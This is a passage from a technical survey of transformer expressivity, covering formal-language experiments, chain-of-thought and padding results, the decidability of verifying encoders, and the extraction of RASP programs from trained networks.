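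The theories overestimate what trained networks learn on some languages and underestimate it on others. Masked hard attention can find the last symbol other than e, but trained softmax networks have trouble with it. Softmax with rounded weights cannot recognise MAJORITY, but trained networks learn it almost perfectly at lengths where the rounding does not yet matter. C-RASP matches the training results in most rows of the table, and it is the only one of the three theories that is right about MAJORITY.

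C-RASP's prediction for the language in the last row is wrong, because C-RASP can compare counts but not their squares. The encoders that Sälzer and colleagues trained did not learn that language exactly, but they did far better on it than you would expect from a theory that puts it in the same category as PARITY.

The opposite error appears in the experiments of Butoi and colleagues. Their best networks scored 0.86 on (01)\* and 0.82 on DYCK-2 with depth at most 3, although both languages have C-RASP programs. For the brackets, a program can keep a separate balance for each type at each of the three depths, and a closing bracket of the wrong type makes one of these balances negative. These scores do not refute the theorem of Huang and colleagues, since 40 symbols may be below the unknown $N_0$ and the networks used fixed sine and cosine encodings, which the theorem does not cover. But the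 existence of a C-RASP program is not enough to predict success in a particular training run.

Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee success either. Transformers do poorly on the language that depends on the last symbol other than e, though it is about as insensitive as FIRST. Changing one random symbol rarely affects which symbol that is. The language is hard because softmax doesn't by itself favour the latest of several equal candidates, unlike PARITY, where the difficulty is that every symbol matters.

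Nearly all the evidence for C-RASP comes from masked networks. The experiments above support narrower conclusions about unmasked encoders. In those experiments, unmasked encoders learn PARITY at one short length at a time and fail on it at lengths they did not train on, but they can sort strings and compare the first symbol with the last. Without position encodings, an unmasked encoder cannot compute the balance at each position, so most C-RASP programs, including the one for DYCK-1, have no direct counterpart in it.

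## What changes when the network may take more steps

An encoder with four layers can build one result on another at most four times, however long the string is. The proofs that place encoders in AC0 or TC0 depend on this fixed depth, so the limits they establish apply to a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A network can exceed these limits by writing symbols and reading them back, or by using more layers on longer strings.

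### Writing a symbol and reading it back

A decoder can generate intermediate symbols before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. For PARITY, it can go through the input one bit at a time and write the parity of the bits so far. On 10110 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last symbol is the answer. Each symbol depends only on the one before it and on one input bit, so the network needs only a few layers.

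Li and colleagues explain that each time the network writes a symbol, the symbol re-enters at the input layer, so the next step can use every layer again.

The same method works for any finite automaton, because the network can write the automaton's state after each input symbol. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that $n + 1$ steps are enough to recognise any regular language on strings of $n$ symbols. That includes W(S5), which a single pass probably cannot recognise.

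Li and colleagues trained transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without intermediate steps, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing one object out of five. A second group of networks wrote out the partial results and did well even with few layers. A third group received the same partial results as training labels but did not read them back, and it did much worse than the second group. The extra information in the labels therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

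Generated symbols don't help every network: the encoder–decoder networks of Ahvonen and colleagues gain no languages from them.

### One move of a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a finite set of states, a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that is over one cell at a time. In each move, the machine uses its state and the symbol under the head to choose a symbol to write, a new state and a direction. A transformer can simulate the machine by writing one output symbol per move that records these three choices. It can work out the symbol under the head from this record, so it never stores the tape.

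Take a machine that flips every bit of a binary number from left to right and then adds 1 from right to left. On 010 it makes six moves:

| Move | State | Head at cell | Reads | Writes | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flip | 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 2 | flip | 2 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 3 | flip | 3 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 4 | flip | 4 | blank | blank | left, change to carry |
| 5 | carry | 3 | 1 | 0 | left |
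| 6 | carry | 2 | 0 | 1 | stop |

The tape now holds 110. Before move 5, the network has written four records. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it finds the symbol under the head in three steps:

1. **Find the head.** It started at cell 1 and has moved right three times and left once, so it is at cell 3.
2. **Find the last visit.** The same sums for the earlier moves give cells 1, 2, 3 and 4. The head was last at cell 3 in move 3.
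3. **Read what the machine wrote then.** In move 3 it wrote a 1. The input has a 0 in that cell, so reading the input again would give the wrong symbol.

The latest record shows that the machine is in the state "carry". A feed-forward layer looks up the rule for that state and the symbol 1, and the network writes "0, carry, left". If the head has never visited a cell, the network reads that cell's symbol from the input, or a blank if the cell is beyond the end of the input.

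Attention computes the sum of past moves as an average, so the cell number $x$ arrives as $x/i$, with a different $i$ at every position. Merrill and Sabharwal cancel the $i$ by applying layer normalisation to $(x/i,\ 1/i,\ -x/i,\ -1/i)$, much as Yao and colleagues did with bracket depths. The dot product of two normalised vectors is then 1 only if the cells are the same. For cells 2 and 3 it is 0.990, but for cells 999 and 1,000 it is only about $5 \times 10^{-13}$ below 1. The construction uses a strict mask and average-hard attention, which selects the highest score however small its lead. Another term in the score selects the latest visit when a cell has been visited several times.

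### How much a given number of steps adds

| Intermediate steps for $n$ symbols | What the network can recognise |
|---|---|
| about $\log n$ | nothing outside AC0 with constant precision, or TC0 with about $\log n$ bits |
| about $n$ | every regular language, and anything a Turing machine decides in linear time |
| about $n^2$ | also whether one-way links join two points in a graph |
| any polynomial in $n$ | exactly the languages in P |
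| no limit | everything a Turing machine can accept |

Allowing a logarithmic number of steps does not raise the upper bound, because a circuit can try every possible text at once. For a string of 1,000 symbols, ten steps that each write one bit give only 1,024 possible texts. For each text, the circuit checks whether the network would have written every bit, given the bits before it. Exactly one text passes, and an OR gate outputs its answer. With 1,000 steps there would be $2^{1000}$ texts, too many for a circuit of polynomial size. Merrill and Sabharwal first showed only that networks taking logarithmically many steps recognise languages in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. Li and colleagues proved the tighter bound, for networks using fixed-point numbers in the TC0 case.

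The result for P follows from simulations in both directions. A transformer can follow any Turing machine that runs in polynomial time, using one step per move. A Turing machine can also run the transformer through $t$ steps in time about $(n+t)^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each new symbol attends to all the earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first exact match between a kind of transformer and a standard complexity class. They warn that the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training can find them.

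Li and colleagues have a different construction, in which the network writes the value of one circuit gate at each step, so $T$ steps evaluate a circuit of $T$ gates. Each number in the network needs only a constant number of bits, but the position encoding has to hold the circuit's wiring, so each input length needs its own network.

### Turing completeness with softmax attention

Early proofs that transformers can simulate every Turing machine relied on hard attention, which can pick out one earlier record exactly. Jiang, Hahn, Zetzsche and Lin extended the result to softmax in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* by simulating counter machines instead. A counter machine has a finite set of states and a few counters, which are whole numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. With enough counters, these machines can do everything Turing machines can. To find a counter's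 value, the network only has to count the changes it has written, which softmax can do with uniform attention.

To accept strings with an even number of a's, the network starts a counter at the number of a's. It writes "minus two" while the counter is above zero and "accept" when the counter is exactly zero. With four a's, the counter goes 4, 2, 0 and the network accepts. With three, it goes 3, 1, −1, where neither rule applies, so the network stops without accepting. C-RASP, the counting language, cannot express this test without intermediate steps.

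Counting is enough to recognise languages in which the order of the symbols doesn't matter, and those whose symbols come in fixed blocks, such as $a^m b^m c^m$. It is not enough to recognise palindromes, even with unlimited steps. For inputs of up to $n$ symbols, a C-RASP program with intermediate steps can do no more than an automaton whose number of states is polynomial in $n$, and recognising palindromes takes exponentially many states.

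Jiang and colleagues remove this limit with a relative position encoding, which adjusts each attention score according to the pair of positions. A single such encoding works for every Turing machine. The network first writes filler until the binary form of the text's total length encodes the input. If a four-symbol string has a's at positions 1 and 3, the pattern for a is 1010. The network can stop at length 42, which is 101010 in binary, because the digits after the leftmost 0 are 1010. The method needs more than two billion symbols for an input of 30 symbols, so it shows what is possible in principle but is not a practical way to compute.

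The paper's experiments used shorter solutions. Jiang and colleagues trained decoders on tasks such as testing whether a number is prime, using inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of 101 to 300 symbols, accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent when numbers were written as runs of symbols. When numbers were written in binary, accuracy was 100 per cent with the relative encoding and at most 0.4 per cent without it.

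The simulation can be faster if the network grows slightly. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) let the number of layers and the width grow with the logarithm of the number of moves. Their softmax network writes a number of symbols proportional to the number of moves. Its internal values are close to −1, 0 or 1 and its attention scores stay well apart, so a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about $10^{38}$ symbols.

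### Tasks that need many steps

Amiri and colleagues proved lower bounds on the number of steps for transformers with leftmost-hard attention. They extended Hahn's method of fixing input symbols until each vector depends on only a few of the rest. Fixing a constant number of further input symbols is then enough to determine any one symbol the network writes. If the constant is 40 and the network writes 50 symbols for a string of 10,000 bits, fixing 2,000 more bits determines the answer, although thousands are still free. PARITY depends on every free bit, so the network must write a number of symbols proportional to the length of the string.

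The bounds for other tasks, apart from constant factors, are:

| Task | Steps needed | Steps that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY of $n$ bits | $n$ | $n$ |
| middle bit of the product of two $n$-bit numbers | $n$ | $n \log n$ |
| median of $n$ numbers | $n$ | $n$ |
| finding whether a path exists in a graph with $E$ one-way links and $V$ points | $E \log V$ | $E \log V$ |

Regular languages in AC0 need no intermediate steps, and all other regular languages need a number proportional to $n$. For PARITY, the intermediate symbols also have to carry information. If the network writes only dots before its answer, it needs more dots than any polynomial in $n$.

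Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on PARITY with strings of up to 500 bits. The networks still succeeded when they wrote only every third running parity, but not when they skipped many more. Writing dots instead helped much less, even when the dots far outnumbered the input bits.

These bounds don't hold for softmax attention in general, since Chiang and Cholak's encoder recognises PARITY with no intermediate steps. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other kind of transformer can learn to solve any of these tasks in fewer steps.

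### More layers for longer strings

The other way out is to let depth grow with the input. The method of merging an automaton's tables in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that a transformer can carry it out in

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers for any regular language. That is 45 layers for 1,000 symbols and 85 for a million. Read the other way, the formula gives what a fixed depth can handle: 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols, and 80 layers for about 262,000. The logarithmic-depth shortcuts of Liu and colleagues need different weights for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal also give a version that repeats the same block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and finishes with nine more, so one set of weights works at every length.

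Trained networks behaved similarly. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on sequences of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects and measured the longest sequences they could handle with at least 95 per cent accuracy. Doubling that length took about five more layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven symbols. By their fitted formulas, a network with 24 layers can handle about 310 symbols, and one with six layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers can handle about 30.

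If TC0 and NC1 differ, a logarithmic number of extra layers therefore adds more computational power than a logarithmic number of written symbols. A written symbol carries only a few bits from one step to the next, whereas a new layer updates the vector at every position. Logarithmic depth is also enough to decide whether a path joins two points in a graph. For 1,000 points, the construction has 38 layers but needs a billion blank symbols after the input as workspace.

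### Blank symbols as workspace

Blank symbols add room for parallel work but no further stages. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses them to evaluate logical formulas. The formula for a\*b\* has two variables, $x$ and $y$, so on aba the network gets nine blanks, one for each pair of positions. At the blank for $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, the network finds an a after a b and marks the failure, which the next layer detects. With $n^k$ blanks for an input of length $n$, a network can evaluate any formula with $k$ variables, including formulas that test whether a majority of pairs meet a condition.

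Transformers with average-hard attention, a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blanks recognise exactly the languages in uniform TC0. Svete and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for softmax attention, with about $\log n$ bits per number and vectors of fixed size. Once the blanks are available, wider vectors don't let the network recognise any more languages. With $n$ blanks per layer, a masked network can also imitate an unmasked encoder, because each block of blanks attends to the whole block before it.

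*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that, for any fixed number of layers, transformers with some larger fixed number recognise more languages, even with polynomially many blanks and constant precision. Recognising languages outside TC0 requires depth that grows with the input length $n$. A padded network that repeats a block of layers about $(\log n)^d$ times, for $d \ge 1$, recognises exactly the languages of polynomial-size threshold circuits of that depth.

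### Systems that write long reasoning and call tools

Current AI systems write long reasoning before they answer, and they can run programs and read the results. Each symbol they write comes from one pass over the text so far, so the theorems about a single pass still apply to it, but those theorems don't bound what a system can work out over thousands of symbols. A language model that cannot tell in one pass whether a string has an odd number of 1s can write the running parity, or call a program that counts the 1s. Amiri and colleagues mention tools as a possible way to avoid the long chains of reasoning that their bounds require.

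The remaining limits are the length of the text, the computation needed to produce it and whether training finds a reliable procedure. Length matters less if a model can periodically replace its reasoning with a summary. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that the text then has to be only about as long as the memory the simulated machine uses, however many moves the machine makes. In their experiments on very hard Sudokus, small networks that used summaries solved the puzzles reliably, while those of the same size without summaries failed once the text grew too long. Larger networks could handle longer texts, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

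In November 2026, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). No upper bound on what a network can compute in a single pass rules out such work.

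## What the results are used for, and how they are misread

Results on expressivity matter for verification, which means proving that a network behaves as it should on every input. The more languages a kind of encoder can recognise, the harder it is to verify any one encoder of that kind. Researchers also use these results to work out which algorithms trained networks run and to decide what to change in the architecture.

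### Does the network accept anything at all?

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies one of the simplest questions about an encoder, whether it accepts at least one string. Many practical checks reduce to this question. Suppose an encoder should accept a file only if a value directly follows every key. Certifying this property means showing that the encoder accepts no string in which a key lacks a value directly after it.

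No program can answer the question for every encoder with average-hard attention, even if the encoder's numbers have only about $\log n$ bits. The proof uses tiling puzzles, each with a finite set of tiles and rules for which tiles may be adjacent in a row and which in a column. Row 0 has one tile, row 1 has two, and so on. The first and last tiles are given. Each row can record one stage of a Turing machine's computation, so no program can decide for every puzzle whether it has a solution.

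Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange write the rows of tiles one after another as a string. For each puzzle they build a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the solutions. Its position encoding contains $i$ and the sum $0 + 1 + \dots + i$, and the first two layers use these to compute each tile's row and column. Position 7, for example, lies between 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, so it holds column 1 of row 3, counting rows from 0. In the third layer, one head attends to the next tile in the string and another to the tile in the same column of the next row, which is $r + 1$ positions later for a tile in row $r$. A feed-forward network checks both pairs, and the fourth layer checks the whole string for violations.

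The question is also undecidable for the two-layer softmax encoders that Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues used to compare polynomials. The case of one softmax layer is still open, according to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026).

The question becomes decidable if the strings have a maximum length $N$, because a program can try them all. This is rarely practical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens.

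Whether an encoder accepts at least one string also becomes decidable if every number has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware. If the position encoding repeats, an encoder that accepts at least one string accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. The proof shortens a longer accepted string by cutting out pieces whose lengths are multiples of the encoding's period, so the remaining symbols keep their encodings. A fixed number of bits can represent only a limited number of values, so in a long enough string some such cut leaves the output unchanged.

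### Small networks with enormous shortest strings

Masked networks can be harder to check than deterministic finite automata. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, by Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, studies masked hard-attention transformers without position encodings, which recognise the star-free languages. Deciding whether such a network accepts at least one string, or whether two of them accept the same strings, is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with exponentially much memory. For deterministic finite automata, both questions take polynomial time.

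The difficulty comes from small networks that accept only very long strings. One example accepts strings that count in binary, with a letter after each number:

$$0000a\#0001b\#0010a\#\cdots\#1111b\#$$

At each #, a head attends to the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by exactly 1. The network's size grows only polynomially with the number of binary digits, but the shortest string it accepts contains every number with that many digits. That string is 96 symbols long for four digits and about 23 million for 20.

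The construction then uses such numbers to label the columns of a tiling. An attention head can find the last tile with the same label, which is the one in the same column of the previous row. A network whose size is polynomial in $m$ can therefore reject every string shorter than $2^{2^m}$. For $m = 10$, that bound has 309 digits.

| Network | Does it accept any string? |
|---|---|
| average-hard attention, positions as above, exact or about $\log n$ bits | undecidable |
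| softmax, two layers, no masks or position encodings | undecidable |
| softmax, one layer | open |
| encoders as in the first row, strings of up to $N$ symbols | NP-complete if cost is measured against $N$, NEXPTIME-complete if against the number of digits in $N$ |
| fixed number of bits, repeating position encoding, no masks | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| fixed number of bits, any position encoding, no masks | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
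| masked hard attention, no position encoding | decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |

NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NEXPTIME contains those for which it can do so in exponential time. The hardness results for networks with a fixed number of bits rely on hard attention. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange leave open whether softmax makes checking easier.

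### What this means for certifying a network

These theorems rule out an automatic tool that gives the right answer for every network in the undecidable classes. They don't rule out a proof about one particular network, or tools that sometimes give no answer.

Practical verifiers for transformers compute a region that contains every output the network could give on a set of inputs. If the whole region is safe, the network is safe on those inputs. If part of it is unsafe, the verifier raises an alarm, which may be false because the region also contains outputs the network can't give. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) report in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that false alarms are frequent. Their method is significantly more precise on most of their tasks, but slower.

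*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* reports only a few known works on verifying transformers. It calls general positive decidability results unexplored, although Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange had already proved some.

Another approach is to verify a program instead of a network. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, check programs in C-RASP, the counting language that predicts fairly well what trained transformers learn. Whether a C-RASP program accepts any string is also undecidable, but their tool often succeeds. It translates each program into Lustre, a language for control software, where every count becomes a running total. A model checker then tries to prove that two programs accept the same strings or to find a string on which they differ.

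In one experiment, the tool received a C-RASP program and had to find the smallest equivalent program it could. Each string the model checker found became a new example for the search. Within the 300-second limit, the tool succeeded on 15 of 18 languages, including a\*b\*, MAJORITY and DYCK-1. The model checker took between 10 and 91 seconds on each of the 15. The failures included balanced brackets with depth limits of 3 and 12.

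Such a proof covers a trained network only if the network computes the same function as the program.

### Finding the program inside a network

The match between transformers and RASP gives interpretability researchers a list of operations to look for in networks. It is easier to turn a program into a network than the reverse, and in 2023 Lindner and colleagues built a compiler, Tracr, that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Because the network's algorithm is known in advance, researchers can test whether an interpretability method recovers it.

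Unlike trained networks, compiled networks use only hard attention and often have more layers than they need, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). The paper describes a collection of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4, and another of 86 programs with their compiled networks. It also describes later work that converts compiled networks into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks.

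In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained networks that could use only hard attention and variables that each take a value from a fixed list. These restrictions let a program translate the trained weights into readable code. The method works only for networks trained this way. Jiang, Hague and colleagues know of no version of it for C-RASP.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They use a dialect of RASP that keeps softmax attention. They first rewrite the whole network as an equivalent program, which is possible if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation. For a network with four layers and four heads that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, this program has 16,201,616 lines. They then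 delete every part whose removal barely changes the output and, where possible, replace learned matrices with standard operations such as "select the positions with the same symbol". These steps shorten the example program to three lines.

One of the extracted programs handles balanced brackets with a depth of at most 4. It averages over a start symbol and all the brackets so far, and allows another opening bracket if

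$$(\text{share of opening brackets}) - (\text{share of closing brackets}) < 4 \times (\text{share of start symbols})$$

After `(((`, the left side is 3/4 and the right side is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the program allows a fourth bracket. After `((((`, both sides are 4/5, so it doesn't allow a fifth. The program is using the same running balance as the hand-built networks, with the single start symbol as the unit.

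The networks had trained on strings of fewer than 50 symbols. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network's predictions on at least 90 per cent of random strings of up to 150 symbols.

| Tasks | Number | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|
| algorithmic tasks on which the network generalised to longer strings | 8 | 8 |
| formal languages on which it generalised | 14 | 9 |
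| algorithmic tasks on which it did not | 3 | 0 |
| formal languages on which it did not | 3 | 0 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that transformers which generalise often run short RASP-like programs. Extraction failed for five of the languages that the networks had learned, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that no simple algorithm exists. For one of the five, brackets of depth 3, the linear replacement for layer normalisation didn't work. Agreement on 90 per cent of strings is also too weak for certification, because a proof about the extracted program doesn't cover the strings on which the network behaves differently.

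All of these networks were small, with at most four layers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, but suggest that language models may contain such programs for particular tasks.

### Adding what the theory finds missing

The textbook machine for context-free languages uses a stack, which a standard transformer doesn't have. Li, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformer with Stack Attention*, add one to each layer. Every position gets a set of attention weights that points to the symbol currently on top of the stack. To push a symbol, position $i$ puts all the weight on itself. To leave the stack alone, it copies the weights of position $i - 1$. To pop, it has to find the symbol below the top one. If the top symbol came from position $j$, the symbol below it was on top just before step $j$, so position $i$ copies the weights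 of position $j - 1$:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | push a | push b | push c | pop | pop |
| Stack, top first | a | b a | c b a | b a | a |
| Position the weights point to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At step 4 the top symbol is the c from position 3, so the weights come from step 2 and point to the b. A real network mixes the three operations in learned proportions at each step, which lets training adjust the stack gradually.

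Li, White and colleagues tested the network on four context-free tasks that Delétang and colleagues had found too hard for ordinary transformers. Stack attention did substantially better on two of them but still struggled on the other two, which involve modular arithmetic. It is also substantially slower, because each step needs the weights of earlier steps, so the positions can no longer all be processed in parallel. The upper bounds for encoders assume a fixed number of parallel rounds, so the stack's extra power comes partly from losing the parallelism that makes transformers fast. DuSell and Chiang, who also added a stack in 2024, claim that their design can recognise every context-free language, but it needs far more memory.

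Other changes suggested by the theory have had smaller effects. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) tested networks that repeat their layers and networks that also get blank symbols as workspace. On evaluating Boolean formulas with operators written between their arguments, repeated layers alone did slightly worse than an ordinary network, and the two changes together did slightly better. Multiplying attention scores by $\log n$ has also had a smaller effect.

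The theory gives little help with choosing a position encoding. Altabaa and colleagues found that the encoding strongly affects whether a transformer generalises to longer strings, and that different tasks need different encodings. No current theory explains these findings.

### From "not at every length" to "not at length 500"

A proof that no single transformer can recognise a language at all lengths doesn't imply that transformers fail at any particular length. Brösamle and Eckstein show how to build, for any finite automaton and any $r$, a hard-attention transformer with $r + 2$ layers that agrees with the automaton on every string of up to $2^r - 1$ symbols. With $r = 9$, 11 layers are enough for strings of up to 511 symbols.

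For PARITY, their formulas give vectors of 24 numbers and feed-forward layers with 70 hidden units. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed encoder with about $\log n$ bits recognises W(S5), but 11 layers are still enough, with vectors of 1,706 numbers and feed-forward layers of about 205,000 hidden units.

A sceptic can go much further and argue that theorems about what happens as strings grow without limit don't constrain real models, because a real model has a maximum input length and so computes a single finite function. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. At that length, the distinction between a constant number of bits and $\log n$ bits also loses its meaning, since 18 bits can number every position and a standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits.

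The proofs also do not give useful length thresholds. If they state a length, it can be as large as $10^{616}$ symbols, the limit for masked softmax networks. The theorems could therefore be true even if no real model ever reaches the lengths at which they matter.

Strobl and colleagues reply that maximum lengths keep growing, and that some predicted failures, such as the one on PARITY, already appear at lengths of up to 50. These failures are good evidence that the theory identifies tasks that are hard in practice, but weaker evidence that the impossibility theorems explain the difficulty, since some softmax encoders do recognise PARITY, and Altabaa and colleagues think the obstacle lies in training.

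A stronger reply is that a network may have to grow to handle longer inputs. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction needs one more layer each time the maximum length doubles, so a network built for 511 symbols is not guaranteed to work at 512. If a language has no solution that works at every length, a network can succeed only up to some limit, and training on short strings gives no reason to expect success on long ones. Experiments such as Li and Cotterell's support this part of the theory at lengths of a few hundred symbols.

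### From an idealised network to a trained one

Every theory leaves out some part of the transformer, and its predictions tend to fail on tasks that depend on that part. Theories that assume hard attention, for example, are wrong about MAJORITY. C-RASP's counts cannot depend on the current symbol, so it classifies k-hop induction, which needs lookups based on that symbol, as hard. But Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that solved the task and generalised to longer inputs.

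BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracles), one of the seven theories compared, makes the wrong prediction for both standard examples. It measures how much information has to pass from the beginning of a string to the rest, allowing a summary of fixed size plus a fixed number of symbols that the later part can look up. By this measure, PARITY is easy because the summary needs only one bit, and MAJORITY is hard because the running count needs about $\log n$ bits. Trained transformers succeed on MAJORITY and fail on PARITY. Since no theorem connects BAPO with transformers, this refutes it only as a description of small trained networks.

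Across the seven theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy. A prediction that a task is easy is often based on a network that someone built by hand. For example, a hand-built two-layer encoder can recognise palindromes, but *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* reports that trained transformers struggle with them.

A correct prediction of difficulty can have the wrong explanation, as with PARITY. Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch, so results on small networks don't transfer directly to large ones.

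### From one pass to a whole system

A limit on what a network can compute in one pass doesn't limit a system that writes intermediate steps or runs programs. People make the opposite mistake when they take a proof that transformers can simulate every Turing machine as a fact about a deployed model. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, point out that such proofs often let the input window or the precision grow with the length of the computation. Those proofs describe a family of transformers, with larger ones for longer inputs, whereas a deployed model has a fixed window and a fixed number of bits.

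What a fixed model can compute on long inputs depends on the software that decides which text it sees at each step. Cui and colleagues compare three arrangements:

| What happens when the text outgrows the window | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| the model replaces the text in its window with a summary of limited length | what a machine with a constant amount of memory can compute |
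| the model reads from the front of the text, and each step deletes the first symbol and adds a new one at the end | what a machine with memory proportional to the input can compute |
| the model can run arbitrary programs | everything a Turing machine can compute |

With summaries, the window can hold only finitely many different texts, and the system reads the rest of the input once from left to right, so it behaves like a finite automaton and recognises only regular languages. In the second arrangement, the text is always as long as the input, so the system can use it as a tape and rewrite it repeatedly. In the third, the programs alone make the system Turing-complete, whatever the transformer does.

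Brösamle and Eckstein show that a network can simulate a machine using summaries no longer than the machine's memory. But if the machine needs more memory on longer inputs, the summaries must grow too, and they eventually exceed a fixed window.

### From a conditional theorem to a fact

Summaries of the field often state without qualification that transformers can't track the rearrangements of five objects or evaluate Boolean formulas. Both claims are about fixed networks in a single pass and depend on the unproved assumption that TC0 differs from NC1. Altabaa and colleagues' chart of the seven theories uses a different mark for tasks whose place depends on a conjecture.

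The verification results also mix claims that depend on unproved assumptions with claims that don't. Checking whether an encoder accepts some string of at most $N$ symbols is NP-complete when running time is measured against $N$, so it has no polynomial-time method if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. The time hierarchy theorem shows, without any such assumption, that no polynomial-time program can solve the EXPSPACE-complete problem for masked hard attention. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin also state that no algorithm can solve that problem in less than doubly exponential time, but this stronger claim depends on standard but unproved assumptions.
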